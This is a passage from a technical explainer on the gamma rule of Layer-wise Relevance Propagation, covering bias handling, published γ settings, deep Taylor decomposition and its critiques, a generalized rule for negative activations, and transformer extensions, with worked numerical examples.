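Step 2 reduces the value sent down from neurons whose inputs cancel. The basic rule would divide by the neuron's own output of 2 and send down 1 instead of 0.444.

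In a fully connected layer, step 3 is a multiplication by the transposed weight matrix. A convolutional layer stores small filters and no such matrix, so Montavon obtains the same numbers from a gradient. Write z_k for the results of step 1 and s_k for those of step 2. Each z_k is a weighted sum of the activations, so its derivative with respect to a_j is the modified weight from j to k. The gradient of

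Σ_k z_k·s_k

with respect to a_j is then the sum over k of the modified weight times s_k, which is what step 3 requires. Libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients automatically because training depends on them. The program needs a single gradient call, and the library takes care of the filter's positions.

The gradient calculation must treat s_k as a constant. If the library also differentiates through the division in step 2, the product z_k·s_k simplifies to R_k, which does not depend on the activations of the layer below, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank. Montavon's code prevents this by marking s_k as a constant before computing the gradient.

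One pass through the four steps is enough for any γ, whereas α2β1 needs two. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the result of step 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron has no active inputs.

VGG-16 contains max-pooling layers, which keep the largest activation in each small patch. Montavon treats them as average-pooling layers in the backward pass. The gamma rule has no effect in these layers because their weights are all positive, so the factor 1 + γ cancels between numerator and denominator, giving the same shares as the basic rule. In the first layer, where the inputs are pixel values that can be negative, he uses a separate rule designed for pixels.

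### Positive and negative biases

Samek, Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra input whose activation is always 1 and whose weight equals the bias. Montavon's code modifies biases in the same way as weights, so a positive bias is multiplied by 1 + γ. Suppose the example neuron has a bias of +2. With γ = 0.25, the terms are 7.5, 5 and −8 for the inputs and 2.5 for the bias, which add up to 7. The inputs get 1.07, 0.71 and −1.14 of the relevance, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.36. The bias would absorb half under the basic rule and a sixth under the z-plus rule.

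With finite γ, a negative bias makes the inputs together receive more relevance than the neuron has. If the bias is −1, they receive 2 times the neuron's relevance under the basic rule, 1.29 times with γ = 0.25, and exactly the neuron's relevance as γ → ∞.

Including and boosting the bias causes these small losses and gains, but it also keeps the denominator from getting too small. For a neuron that fires, the denominator equals the activation plus γ times the total positive input, so it can never be smaller than the activation.

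Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores exact conservation but removes this safeguard. For the earlier neuron with a bias of 2 and a third contribution of −9.9, a γ of 0.25 reduces the basic rule's shares of 60, 40 and −99 to 2.88, 1.92 and −3.81. But a larger bias lets a neuron activate despite larger negative contributions. If the contributions are +6, +4 and −12.4 and the bias is 3, the neuron's output is 0.6, the denominator is 12.5 − 12.4 = 0.1, and the shares are 75, 50 and −124. Without the bias, the gamma rule moves the point where the denominator is zero from c = 1 to c = 1 + γ. Beyond that point the denominator is negative and every share changes sign, so the input that suppressed the neuron appears to support it.

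Binder and colleagues (2025) warn that a small γ can bring the denominator close to zero, and they impose a condition to prevent this. In the notation used for the example neuron, it requires γ > 1 and c < √γ. At γ = 100, a neuron's negative input may then be up to ten times its positive input, and the positive shares sum to at most 1.11 and the negative shares to no less than −0.11. They did not check whether the networks in their experiments met the condition. The condition also excludes values such as 0.1 and 0.25, so at these settings only the bias can protect against a near-zero denominator, either by staying in the denominator or by being zero or negative.

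The gamma rule fails for a neuron that fires only because of its bias. In the earlier example with contributions of −1 and −2, and the bias left out of the denominator, the shares are 1/3 and 2/3 for every γ. Relevance is conserved, but both inputs get credit for an activation that they reduced, and the limit as γ → ∞ is no longer the z-plus rule.

### Values of γ in use

Published values of γ vary with their purpose and span four orders of magnitude. Montavon uses 0.1 in a lower layer of a small fully connected classifier for handwritten digits, and 0.25 in the first three of the five convolutional blocks of VGG-16. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* applies the rule to the same three blocks but varies γ to compare the results.

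Zennit is a PyTorch library for LRP. One example in its *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* replaces the default γ with 0.5 to show how to change the setting, not to recommend that value. As written, the code loads the network with random weights, so the resulting heatmap is meaningless. Binder and colleagues used values of 100 and 1,000, far above the others, because their theoretical bounds require a large γ.

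| Source | γ | Network | Weight of an opposing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon | 0.1 | Digit classifier | 91% |
| Montavon | 0.25 | VGG-16 | 80% |
| Zennit | 0.5 | VGG-11 | 67% |
| Binder and colleagues | 100 | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S, Swin-V2-Tiny | 1% |
| Binder and colleagues | 1,000 | The same three | 0.1% |

The last column is 1/(1 + γ). By this measure, the values in the two tutorials are closer to the basic rule than to the z-plus rule in how they weight a single contribution, even though they remove most of the inflation at heavily cancelling neurons.

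At these low settings the heatmap still shows negative relevance. Montavon explains the score for "castle" on a street photograph with γ = 0.25 in the lower layers. The outline of the castle is red (positive), while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue (negative). The blue may not come from the gamma rule, because the upper layers use the basic and epsilon rules, which also produce negative relevance. Even the z-plus rule would carry that relevance down to the pixels.

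Samek, Arras and colleagues consider α1β0's lack of parameters an advantage. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying α1β0 in every hidden layer, and searching over rules and parameters if the task offers an objective measure of explanation quality. The best value of γ depends on the measure used, and researchers have compared values using several measures.

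## Why the rules are used in early layers

Montavon's code for VGG-16 applies the gamma rule in the first three convolutional blocks and other rules, mainly the basic and epsilon rules, above them. The formula doesn't require this split, because the gamma rule limits the shares of relevance that a neuron with heavily cancelling inputs passes down, whatever layer the neuron is in. The case for using it in early layers rests on how gradients behave in deep networks and how little a single pixel matters to the classification. A separate argument, deep Taylor decomposition, derives the gamma and z-plus rules from Taylor expansions, but it does little to explain the split because it supports these rules in nearly every layer.

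### Noisy gradients

Under the basic rule, relevance follows the gradient, which is the amount by which the logit would change per unit of change in an activation. To see this, write a neuron's relevance as R_k = a_k·g_k, as before. If the denominator includes the bias, it equals a_k for every neuron that fires, and the rule becomes

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / a_k) · a_k·g_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk·g_k

where the sums run over the firing neurons. So g_j = Σ_k w_jk·g_k, which is the chain rule that training software uses to compute gradients. At the input, the basic rule gives each pixel its value times its gradient. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this observation to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and co-workers.

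Gradients in deep ReLU networks are erratic. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each region of the input space. At the border between regions, where a neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps even though the output changes continuously. Sixt and Landgraf note that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth in the worst case.

A small artificial network shows how bad this can get. Each of its ten layers computes 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Over this range of inputs, the network's output stays between 0 and 1 but rises and falls 512 times, with a slope of +1,024 or −1,024 throughout. For an input of 0.3, the output is 0.8 and the basic rule gives the input a relevance of −307. For an input of about 0.3016, the output is again 0.8, but the relevance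 is +309. In both cases, the biases absorb the difference between the output and the input's relevance.

Samek, Arras and colleagues call this effect shattered gradients, following Balduzzi and co-workers (2017), and conclude that methods relying on gradients will systematically produce noisy explanations. They say propagation methods such as LRP do not have this problem, but the basic rule must, because in a ReLU network it gives the same result as multiplying the input by the gradient.

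Under the gamma rule, a neuron's relevance messages shrink as its output falls toward zero, so the heatmap hardly changes when the neuron switches off. Under the basic rule, the same neuron can send large messages until it switches off, and then none.

This argument applies to the early layers because they are far from the output. Only a few layers lie between the logit and the top of the network, so gradients there have had little chance to shatter, whereas the gradient at a pixel depends on all 16 layers of VGG-16. But the argument doesn't determine where to change rules. The gamma rule in the lower blocks avoids adding new noise and cannot remove noise that the basic rule has already put into the relevance from above. If noise were the only concern, one would use the gamma rule everywhere.

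### Single pixels and groups of pixels

Another reason to favour positive contributions near the pixels is that the sign of one pixel's effect is hard to determine, while the effect of a group of pixels is much clearer. Convolution makes this harder because the same filter is applied at neighbouring positions, so a given pixel can be multiplied by a positive weight at one position and a negative weight at the next.

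Four neighbouring inputs in an early layer might have activations 8, 6, 3 and 1, as at the soft edge of a bright object. A filter with weights +1 and −1 responds where the activations fall from left to right, and its outputs at the three positions are 8 − 6 = 2, 6 − 3 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2. Each of the two middle inputs raises one neuron and lowers another, so its net relevance depends on which of those neurons matters more to the logit. In the table, the outer neurons have g = 1 and the middle one has g = 0.5 or g = 1.5.

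| Rule | Relevance of the four inputs, g = 0.5 | Relevance of the four inputs, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 8, −3, 1.5, −1 | 8, 3, −1.5, −1 |
| γ = 0.25 | 5, −0.5, 1.7, −0.7 | 5, 4.5, −0.3, −0.7 |
| γ = 1 | 3.2, 0.8, 1.9, −0.4 | 3.2, 4.8, 0.9, −0.4 |
| z-plus rule | 2, 1.5, 2, 0 | 2, 4.5, 2, 0 |

Under the basic rule, the relevance of both middle inputs changes sign when g changes, and shattering makes g unreliable. With γ = 0.25 it still changes sign, though the negative values are small, and with γ = 1 it stays positive. Every rule gives the group a total of 5.5 in the left column and 8.5 in the right, because each rule conserves relevance at each neuron. The rules differ only in how they divide that total within the group.

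The small receptive fields of early neurons also limit the damage that a crude rule can do near the input. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017) that by the time relevance reaches the lower layers, it has already been assigned to the right neurons, and the last step involves only a few neighbouring pixels. In VGG-16, a neuron at the end of the third block takes its input from a 40-by-40-pixel square of the 224-by-224 image, so a rule used only in the first three blocks can move relevance within such a square but not across the image.

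The argument is weaker as a case for these particular rules. If only the group's total is trustworthy, the consistent choice would be to divide it evenly, as the "flat" rule that practitioners sometimes use in the lowest layers does. The z-plus rule instead gives each neuron's relevance to the input with the positive weight, which here is always the brighter one. It also removes negative relevance by construction. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper that requiring a positive heatmap means assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. That assumption does little harm for the two sides of an edge, because the dark side is part of what the filter detected.

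### Signed evidence in the upper layers

The assumption does more harm in the fully connected layers. These layers have no sliding filter to give one input opposite signs at adjacent positions, and each weight connects two particular features, so a negative weight is usually meaningful. VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons in its last hidden layer and must distinguish 1,000 classes, so most of those neurons must serve several classes, and a feature that supports one class will often count against another. Gradients are also least noisy in these layers. A rule that discards opposing evidence here tends to produce the same heatmap for every class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that most methods of this kind give explanations that do not depend on the parameters of the later layers.

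Researchers stop using these rules at different layers. Montavon stops after the third block, while Kohlbrenner and co-workers (2020), according to Sixt and Landgraf, use the z-plus rule in all the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected ones. Sixt and Landgraf also list the reasons that Montavon and co-workers gave in 2019 for combining the basic, epsilon and gamma rules, including "spurious variations" and the spreading of relevance, and call them rather vague. The example with four inputs makes the argument about spreading precise, but it gives no formula for the layer at which to stop.

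### Deep Taylor decomposition

The theoretical argument starts from a way of explaining any smooth function by comparison with a reference input. If f is the score for "building" and x the image, the first-order Taylor expansion around a second image x̃ is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + ε

where ε collects the higher-order terms. If f(x̃) = 0, then x̃ is a root point, and the terms of the sum divide the whole score among the pixels, apart from ε. Each pixel's relevance is its gradient at the root times the amount by which it differs from the root.

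The relevance scores depend on the choice of the root point x̃. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), the preprint of the 2017 paper, illustrates a good root with a photograph of a building. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The trees and sky are unchanged, so their difference from the root is zero and they receive no relevance. If the root were a blank image, every pixel would differ from it, and the trees would receive positive or negative relevance. A nearer root should therefore give a better explanation, because it removes what made the score positive and leaves the context unchanged. Samek, Arras and colleagues likewise attribute spurious negative relevance to distant reference points.

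Such a root is hard to find for a whole network, and the search may have no efficient solution. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues also report that in large networks the nearest root x̃ often looks identical to the original image x, so a person cannot interpret the difference x − x̃. They therefore expand each neuron separately.

This requires a formula for the neuron's relevance in terms of its inputs. They write it as the neuron's activation times a factor, R_k = a_k·c_k (the factor c_k here is not the cancellation ratio), and treat the factor as constant while the inputs vary. The relevance is then itself a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights. To find its root, start at the activations a and move along a direction v until the neuron's output reaches zero:

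ã = a − t·v, with t = a_k / Σ_j w_jk·v_j

Substituting this root into the expansion, the constant factor cancels and input j receives the share

w_jk·v_j / Σ_j w_jk·v_j

Each choice of direction therefore produces a propagation rule. Moving toward the origin, with v = a, gives the basic rule. Setting v_j = a_j·(1 + γ) for inputs with positive weights and v_j = a_j for the others gives the gamma rule. The search then runs along the line a − t·a⊙(1 + γ·1[w>0]), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and 1[w>0] is 1 for a positive weight and 0 otherwise. Moving only the inputs with positive weights gives the z-plus rule. The 2016 summary by Samek, Montavon and colleagues describes this search as progressively deactivating the inputs that contribute positively until almost no relevance remains.

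The example neuron has activations 3, 2 and 4, weights +2, +2 and −2, and an output of 2. At γ = 0 the denominator of t is 2, so t = 1 and the root is the origin, where every input is zero, including the one that lowered the output. At γ = 1 the search direction is (6, 4, 4), the denominator is 12 and t = 1/6. The inputs with positive weights shrink by 33% and the other by 17%. In the z-plus limit only the inputs with positive weights shrink, by 20%.

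| Search direction | Root point | Distance from (3, 2, 4) | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (basic rule) | (0, 0, 0) | 5.39 | 3, 2, −4 |
| γ = 0.25 | (1.33, 0.89, 2.22) | 2.68 | 1.67, 1.11, −1.78 |
| γ = 1 | (2, 1.33, 3.33) | 1.37 | 1, 0.67, −0.67 |
| Limit of large γ (z-plus rule) | (2.4, 1.6, 4) | 0.72 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| Nearest root | (2.67, 1.67, 4.33) | 0.58 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

As γ grows, the root moves closer to the actual activations and the large shares of opposite sign shrink. For this neuron at least, the table supports the link between distant roots and negative relevance.

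The last row shows that a nearer root is not always better. The nearest root lies in the direction of the weights, and Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues derive the w² rule from it for inputs that can take any real value. This root is admissible for the example neuron because all the root's values are positive. But it switches the neuron off partly by raising the opposing input from 4 to 4.33, so it credits that input with a third of the relevance. The w² rule would also give relevance to an input with zero activation. The z-plus root is attractive because it is fairly near and only removes activation that was present. The condition that a root should only remove activation comes from the researchers' judgement about what an explanation should look like, not from the Taylor expansion.

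### Where the derivation applies

*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* states two conditions for deriving the z-plus rule: the inputs must be non-negative, and the bias must be zero or negative to guarantee a root. After a ReLU layer, an admissible root must have no negative entries, because no image could produce them. Without a bias, the gamma rule always meets this condition, because the root search shrinks the inputs with positive weights by the fraction (1 + γ)(1 − c)/(1 + γ − c), where c is again the cancellation ratio, and this fraction never exceeds 1 for a neuron that fires.

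Sixt and Landgraf observe that the gamma rule can lead to roots outside the permitted range, and a positive bias is one way this can happen. If the example neuron has a bias of +2, its output is 4. At γ = 0, t becomes 2 and the root is (−3, −2, −4).

Pixels are the other exception, because some of them are negative after preprocessing. In the earlier case of two inputs 3 and −2.9 with weights of +2, the gamma rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so for every γ the shares are 30 and −29 and the root is the origin. For the first layer, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues use the fact that each pixel lies between a lowest value l ≤ 0 and a highest value h ≥ 0. Their search moves pixels with positive weights toward l and pixels with negative weights toward h, which gives pixel i a share proportional to

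x_i·w_ij − l_i·w⁺_ij − h_i·w⁻_ij

where w⁻_ij is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Suppose pixels range from −0.5 to 1.5, and two of them have values 1 and 0.5 and weights +2 and −1. The terms are 2 + 1 = 3 and −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. No share can be negative, and the pixel with the negative weight gets credit for not being brighter than it was.

The α2β1 rule has no derivation of this kind. The 2016 summary by Samek, Montavon and colleagues recommends α2β1 but derives only α1β0 from a root search. Working backwards from the α2β1 shares for the example neuron gives the root (1.8, 1.2, 3), which is admissible. In general, the implied root reduces supporting inputs by the fraction 2(1 − c) and opposing ones by (1 − c)/c. Both fractions exceed 1 when c is below one half, which makes the activations negative and the root inadmissible. For the neuron whose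 opposing contribution was only −0.1, the first activation would have to fall from 3 to −2.94. So α2β1 fits the theory only at neurons whose opposing contributions total at least half of the supporting ones.

None of this is specific to the early layers. The 2017 paper applies the z-plus rule to every layer except the first, because its argument for treating the factor c_k as constant assumes that the layer above used the z-plus rule too. In that argument, each input affects the factor only through sums over many neurons, so its influence is diluted. The experimental support comes from a network with two detection-pooling layers, trained to find a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. The researchers compared the constant factor with a version that learned to predict each neuron's relevance, and judged the heatmaps to be of similar quality. This is some support for using the constant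 factor in a small network with biases held at or below zero, but it is weak evidence for a network with 16 layers.

### The objection from linear regions

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory does not meet its own conditions. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. Their first proposition shows that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. A root for one layer's activations must still lie in a region where the rest of the network, from that layer to the logit, is linear. The formula for t ensures only that a single neuron reaches zero. Neurons in higher layers may switch on or off before that point, and then the factor c_k is no longer constant.

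They checked this on a network with three layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per hidden layer, with random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. The two gradients should always agree, but with γ = 1 they agreed in 38.70% of cases, and 13.85% of the roots left the network's output unchanged, though a root should change it. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the share of roots in the same region as their input may be lower than 38.70%.

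In Sixt and Landgraf's printed pseudocode, the step length is the neuron's relevance divided by Σ_j w_jk·v_j, whereas the derivation uses the neuron's activation instead of its relevance. The two agree only if c_k = 1, so some of the tested points may not be the ones the theory prescribes. It is unclear how much this affects the percentages. The network was also tiny and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf defend this because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, which is fair, but the test doesn't show how large the error is in a trained classifier. They expect it to be worse, since deeper networks have more regions.

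Sixt and Landgraf's other objection is theoretical. If the root of each layer stays fixed while the input moves slightly, as the basic rule's root at the origin does when there are no biases, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, and the noise it was supposed to avoid returns. If the root moves with the input, as it does under the z-plus rule and under the gamma rule with γ above zero, the relevance passed to the layer below depends on how the root moves. The theory places almost no restriction on that movement, so a suitable choice can justify any heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, which four axioms determine uniquely. Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions but would introduce higher-order derivatives with each layer.

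Both sides already agreed on part of this. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues had written that one cannot list every property a heatmap should have, and had shown that a heatmap with all its relevance on the first pixel satisfies their formal requirements. Arras and co-workers defended α1β0 in 2022 with evidence that its heatmaps picked out the right objects in a question-answering task. That evidence does not depend on the derivation. Sixt and Landgraf dispute what it shows, citing class specificity.

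The objection most weakens the claim that deep Taylor decomposition makes LRP trustworthy, which Sixt and Landgraf quote from a 2022 review. It weakens the practical case for the gamma rule in the layers near the pixels much less. The rule limits a neuron's absolute shares and makes the neuron fade smoothly as it switches off. Both properties follow from the formula by simple algebra, whether or not any root point lies in the right region.

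## Extending gamma to negative activations

ReLU outputs are never negative, so boosting positive weights after a ReLU is the same as boosting positive contributions. The gamma rule's limit on a neuron's shares depends on this equivalence, which fails in the many networks that have activations of both signs. A leaky ReLU multiplies a negative sum by a small slope instead of replacing it with zero. GELU, which is common in transformers, gives slightly negative outputs for negative sums. Normalization layers subtract a mean, so many of their outputs are negative even when all their inputs are positive.

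### How the simple rule fails

Suppose a neuron's inputs have activations 2, −1 and −2 and weights 3, −4 and 4. The contributions are +6, +4 and −8 and the output is 2, as in the example neuron. But here the second input has a negative weight and a positive contribution, and the third has a positive weight and a negative contribution.

The simple gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ. At γ = 1 the contributions become 12, 4 and −16, which sum to zero, so the shares are undefined. The rule doubles the opposing contribution and leaves one of the supporting contributions unchanged.

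Other values of γ also give bad results. At γ = 0.25 the altered contributions are 7.5, 4 and −10, and the shares are 5, 2.67 and −6.67. The absolute values of the shares sum to 14.3, compared with 9 under the basic rule, so the inflation gets worse. At γ = 2 the denominator is −2 and the shares are −9, −2 and 12, all with the wrong sign.

If z_k is the neuron's sum before the activation function, the denominator of the simple rule is

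z_k + γ·Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk

The second term is never negative after a ReLU, but it can be negative when activations have both signs, and here it is −2γ. The shares still sum to 1 whenever they are defined, so comparing the pixels' total relevance with the logit does not reveal the error.

One possible repair is to boost positive contributions instead of positive weights, as Binder and colleagues do in their 2025 paper on averaged attributions. This works for the neuron above but not for one with a negative output. If the three weights are −3, 4 and −4 instead, the contributions are −6, −4 and +8, which sum to −2. At γ = 0.25, the value in Montavon's code for VGG-16, the 8 becomes 10 and the denominator is zero.

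### The generalized rule

Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, extended the gamma rule to leaky-ReLU networks by choosing which contributions to boost according to the sign of z_k. Let a⁺_j = max(0, a_j) and a⁻_j = min(0, a_j), and define w⁺_jk and w⁻_jk in the same way. A neuron with z_k > 0 sends input j the message

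R_{j←k} = [a⁺_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk) + a⁻_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁻_jk)] / Σ_{0,j} [a⁺_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk) + a⁻_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁻_jk)] · R_k

A neuron with z_k < 0 sends

R_{j←k} = [a⁺_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁻_jk) + a⁻_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk)] / Σ_{0,j} [a⁺_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁻_jk) + a⁻_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk)] · R_k

The relevance of input j is the sum of these messages over all k. The sum Σ_{0,j} runs over all the inputs and the bias. (The printed formula has w_ij in several places where only w_jk makes sense.)

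When z_k is positive, the rule boosts positive activations with positive weights and negative activations with negative weights, which are the two combinations that make a positive contribution. When z_k is negative, it boosts the two combinations that make a negative contribution. In terms of contributions, the shares are

(z_jk + γ·z⁺_jk) / (z_k + γ·p_k) if z_k > 0

(z_jk + γ·z⁻_jk) / (z_k + γ·n_k) if z_k < 0

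where p_k and n_k include the bias. In both cases the added term in the denominator has the same sign as z_k, so the denominator is never closer to zero than z_k itself.

For the neuron with contributions +6, +4 and −8, γ = 1 gives 12, 8 and −8, which sum to 12. The shares are 1, 0.67 and −0.67, the same as for the example neuron with non-negative activations.

| γ | Simple rule | Generalized rule |
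|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | 3, 2, −4 | 3, 2, −4 |
| 0.25 | 5, 2.67, −6.67 | 1.67, 1.11, −1.78 |
| 1 | undefined | 1, 0.67, −0.67 |
| 2 | −9, −2, 12 | 0.82, 0.55, −0.36 |
| Limit of large γ | −3, 0, 4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

In a ReLU network, the generalized rule reduces to the simple gamma rule. No activation is negative, so the terms with a⁻_j vanish. A neuron with z_k < 0 outputs zero and so has no relevance to pass on, which removes the second case.

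The two rules can differ in the first layer even in a ReLU network, because pixel values can be negative. With inputs 3 and −2.9 and both weights equal to +2, the simple rule gives shares of 30 and −29 for every γ. The generalized rule gives 4.41 and −3.41 at γ = 0.25, and 1.94 and −0.94 at γ = 1.

### Neurons with a negative output

With weights −3, 4 and −4, the first two inputs lower the neuron's output and the third raises it. The contributions sum to −2, which a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 turns into an output of −0.2. At γ = 1 the generalized rule changes the contributions to −12, −8 and +8, and dividing them by their sum of −12 again gives shares of 1, 0.67 and −0.67.

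These shares make sense once they are multiplied by the neuron's relevance. If each unit of the neuron's activation adds one to the logit, the neuron's relevance is −0.2, because its negative output lowered the logit. The first two inputs get −0.2 and −0.13, and the third gets +0.13 because it kept the output from going lower.

| Rule | Input 1 (−6) | Input 2 (−4) | Input 3 (+8) |
|---|---|---|---|
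| Basic rule | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Generalized gamma, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Positive contributions boosted, γ = 1 | −1 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| α1β0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| α2β1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 2 |

The α1β0 rule divides relevance among the positive contributions, so it gives everything to the third input, the only one that opposed the negative output. That input receives −0.2, so it appears to have lowered the logit, although it raised it. Grouping inputs by the sign of their contributions instead of their weights does not help, because the rule still attributes the output to the positive contributions. The α2β1 rule gives all three inputs relevance of the wrong sign.

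The generalized gamma rule avoids this at any γ. As γ grows, its shares for this neuron approach 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so in the limit only the negative contributions receive relevance. The rule therefore approaches α1β0 at neurons with positive outputs and its mirror image at neurons with negative outputs.

The shares jump at z_k = 0, where the rule switches between the two cases. Suppose γ = 1 and a neuron receives contributions of +6, +4 and a negative one. If the negative contribution is slightly smaller than 10 in magnitude, the shares are about 1.2, 0.8 and −1. If it is slightly larger, they are about −0.6, −0.4 and 2. The jump does not disturb the heatmap as long as the neuron's relevance is its activation times a bounded factor, because the activation is close to zero on both sides of the jump and the shares are bounded for γ above zero.

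This holds only if the activation function is zero at zero. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) state this condition in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* when they extend the rule from leaky ReLUs to other activation functions. GELU and tanh meet the condition, but the sigmoid does not because it outputs 0.5 at zero. Bley and colleagues credit the generalized rule to a 2022 paper by Keyl and co-workers on protein networks in cancer patients, although Andéol and colleagues had published the formula a year earlier.

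### Settings in leaky-ReLU and other networks

Andéol and colleagues needed the rule for a network that reads both black-and-white handwritten digits and coloured house numbers. They had trained it to represent the two kinds of digits in the same way and wanted to know whether it had learned to ignore colour. The network alternates convolutions, batch normalization, leaky ReLUs and max-pooling. Before running LRP, they merged each batch normalization into the neighbouring convolution, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the max-pooling layers, all the relevance goes to the input with the largest activation.

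They set γ = 0.25 in layers 1–17 and γ = 0 in layers 18–35 because, they argued, the first layers most need the added robustness. When they changed the colours of synthetic digits, the heatmap colours changed to match, so the network still used colour. These results show that the generalized rule is usable, but they did not test whether its heatmaps are better than those of other rules.

Bley and colleagues explain why a group of networks disagrees about an input, as measured by the variance of their predictions. They compute an LRP explanation for each network and take the covariance of these explanations.

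| Network | γ in the generalized rule |
|---|---|
| Leaky-ReLU digit classifier (Andéol and colleagues) | 0.25 in layers 1–17, 0 in layers 18–35 |
| Fully connected networks for tabular data (Bley and colleagues) | 0.2 in every layer |
| VGG-16 trained on faces (Bley and colleagues) | 0.1 in convolutional layers, 0.01 in dense layers |
| Convolutional networks for electricity prices (Bley and colleagues) | 0.3 in convolutional layers, 0.1 in dense layers |

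The tabular networks have ReLU hidden layers, so the generalized rule matters only at the input and output. The inputs can be negative because Bley and colleagues subtract each feature's mean, and the output can be negative because the networks perform regression.

To test the explanations, they removed features from the most to the least relevant and recorded how fast the variance fell. Lower scores are better. Their method averaged 0.269 over seven datasets using LRP with γ = 0.2, and 0.291 with gradient times input in place of LRP. LRP did better on six datasets and tied on the seventh. When they estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off neurons instead, LRP averaged 0.354 and gradient times input averaged 0.371, though LRP did worse on one dataset.

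In a ReLU network, gradient times input gives the same result as the basic rule, so this compares γ = 0.2 with γ = 0. The comparison favours a modest γ, but it cannot show how much treating negative values separately contributed, because it did not include the simple gamma rule.

Even under the generalized rule, an input of exactly zero contributes nothing and gets no relevance, whatever the value of γ. If zero stands for the average electricity demand, the heatmap can never show that average demand mattered. For the electricity prices, Bley and colleagues therefore replaced each input x with the four values 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, at least one of which is always non-zero. They did this before training, so the method does not help with a network that is already trained.

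### Vision transformers

A vision transformer computes its attention weights from the image itself, so it contains products of two activations as well as linear layers. The gamma rule does not cover these products, softmax functions, or normalization layers.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived separate rules for these operations. When two activations are multiplied, each receives half of the relevance, and normalization layers pass relevance through unchanged. They use the gamma rule only in the linear layers of vision transformers and keep the epsilon rule for language models, whose heatmaps do not have the same visible noise.

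They measured faithfulness by replacing parts of the input, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output, so higher is better. The table gives results for ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet.

| Method | Score on ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 |
| Input times gradient | 0.80 |
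| CP-LRP with the epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP, a method based on many altered inputs | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 |

CP-LRP is an earlier version of LRP for transformers that stops relevance from flowing through the attention weights. In the vision transformer, most of the gain over CP-LRP came from gamma. Changing CP-LRP's linear layers from epsilon to gamma raised its score by 3.53, and AttnLRP's new attention rules added only 0.13. The attention rules mattered much more on the language model LLaMa 2, where neither method uses gamma. There they raised the score for predicting Wikipedia text from 7.85 to 10.93. The gain from gamma also depended on the value of γ, and Achtibat and colleagues list the need to adjust it as an open problem.

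*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) extends AttnLRP's attention rules to newer vision transformers that restrict attention to small windows or progressively merge patches. In layers that merge patches or otherwise lower the resolution, it uses the z-plus rule, which has no γ to adjust.

These layers are linear and can take their inputs from a normalization layer, so negative activations matter there too. If the z-plus rule sorts inputs by the sign of their weights, the inputs with activations 2, −1 and −2 get shares of −3, 0 and 4, as in the limit of the simple gamma rule. If it sorts them by the sign of their contributions, it assigns relevance to the wrong inputs at neurons with a negative output, as α1β0 does.

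Nishankar and colleagues emphasize conservation, which they verify to machine precision. This check can reveal errors such as missing rules. When they extended AttnLRP to five of the newer networks without adding rules for the missing operations, relevance either fell to exactly zero or grew several times over, yet the heatmaps still passed tests of whether they located the object. But checking conservation cannot detect a failure of the z-plus rule on negative values, because the shares sum to 1 however the rule sorts the inputs. Their comparison with Shapley values is more likely to detect it, since it measures how relevance is divided as well as the total.

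### Splitting the network into two streams

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, remove the negative weights altogether. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as two parallel streams whose weights are all non-negative and whose difference equals the original network. Write each activation as a_j = u_j − v_j, with one part in each stream. The next layer then computes

P_k = Σ_j (u_j·w⁺_jk + v_j·|w⁻_jk|)

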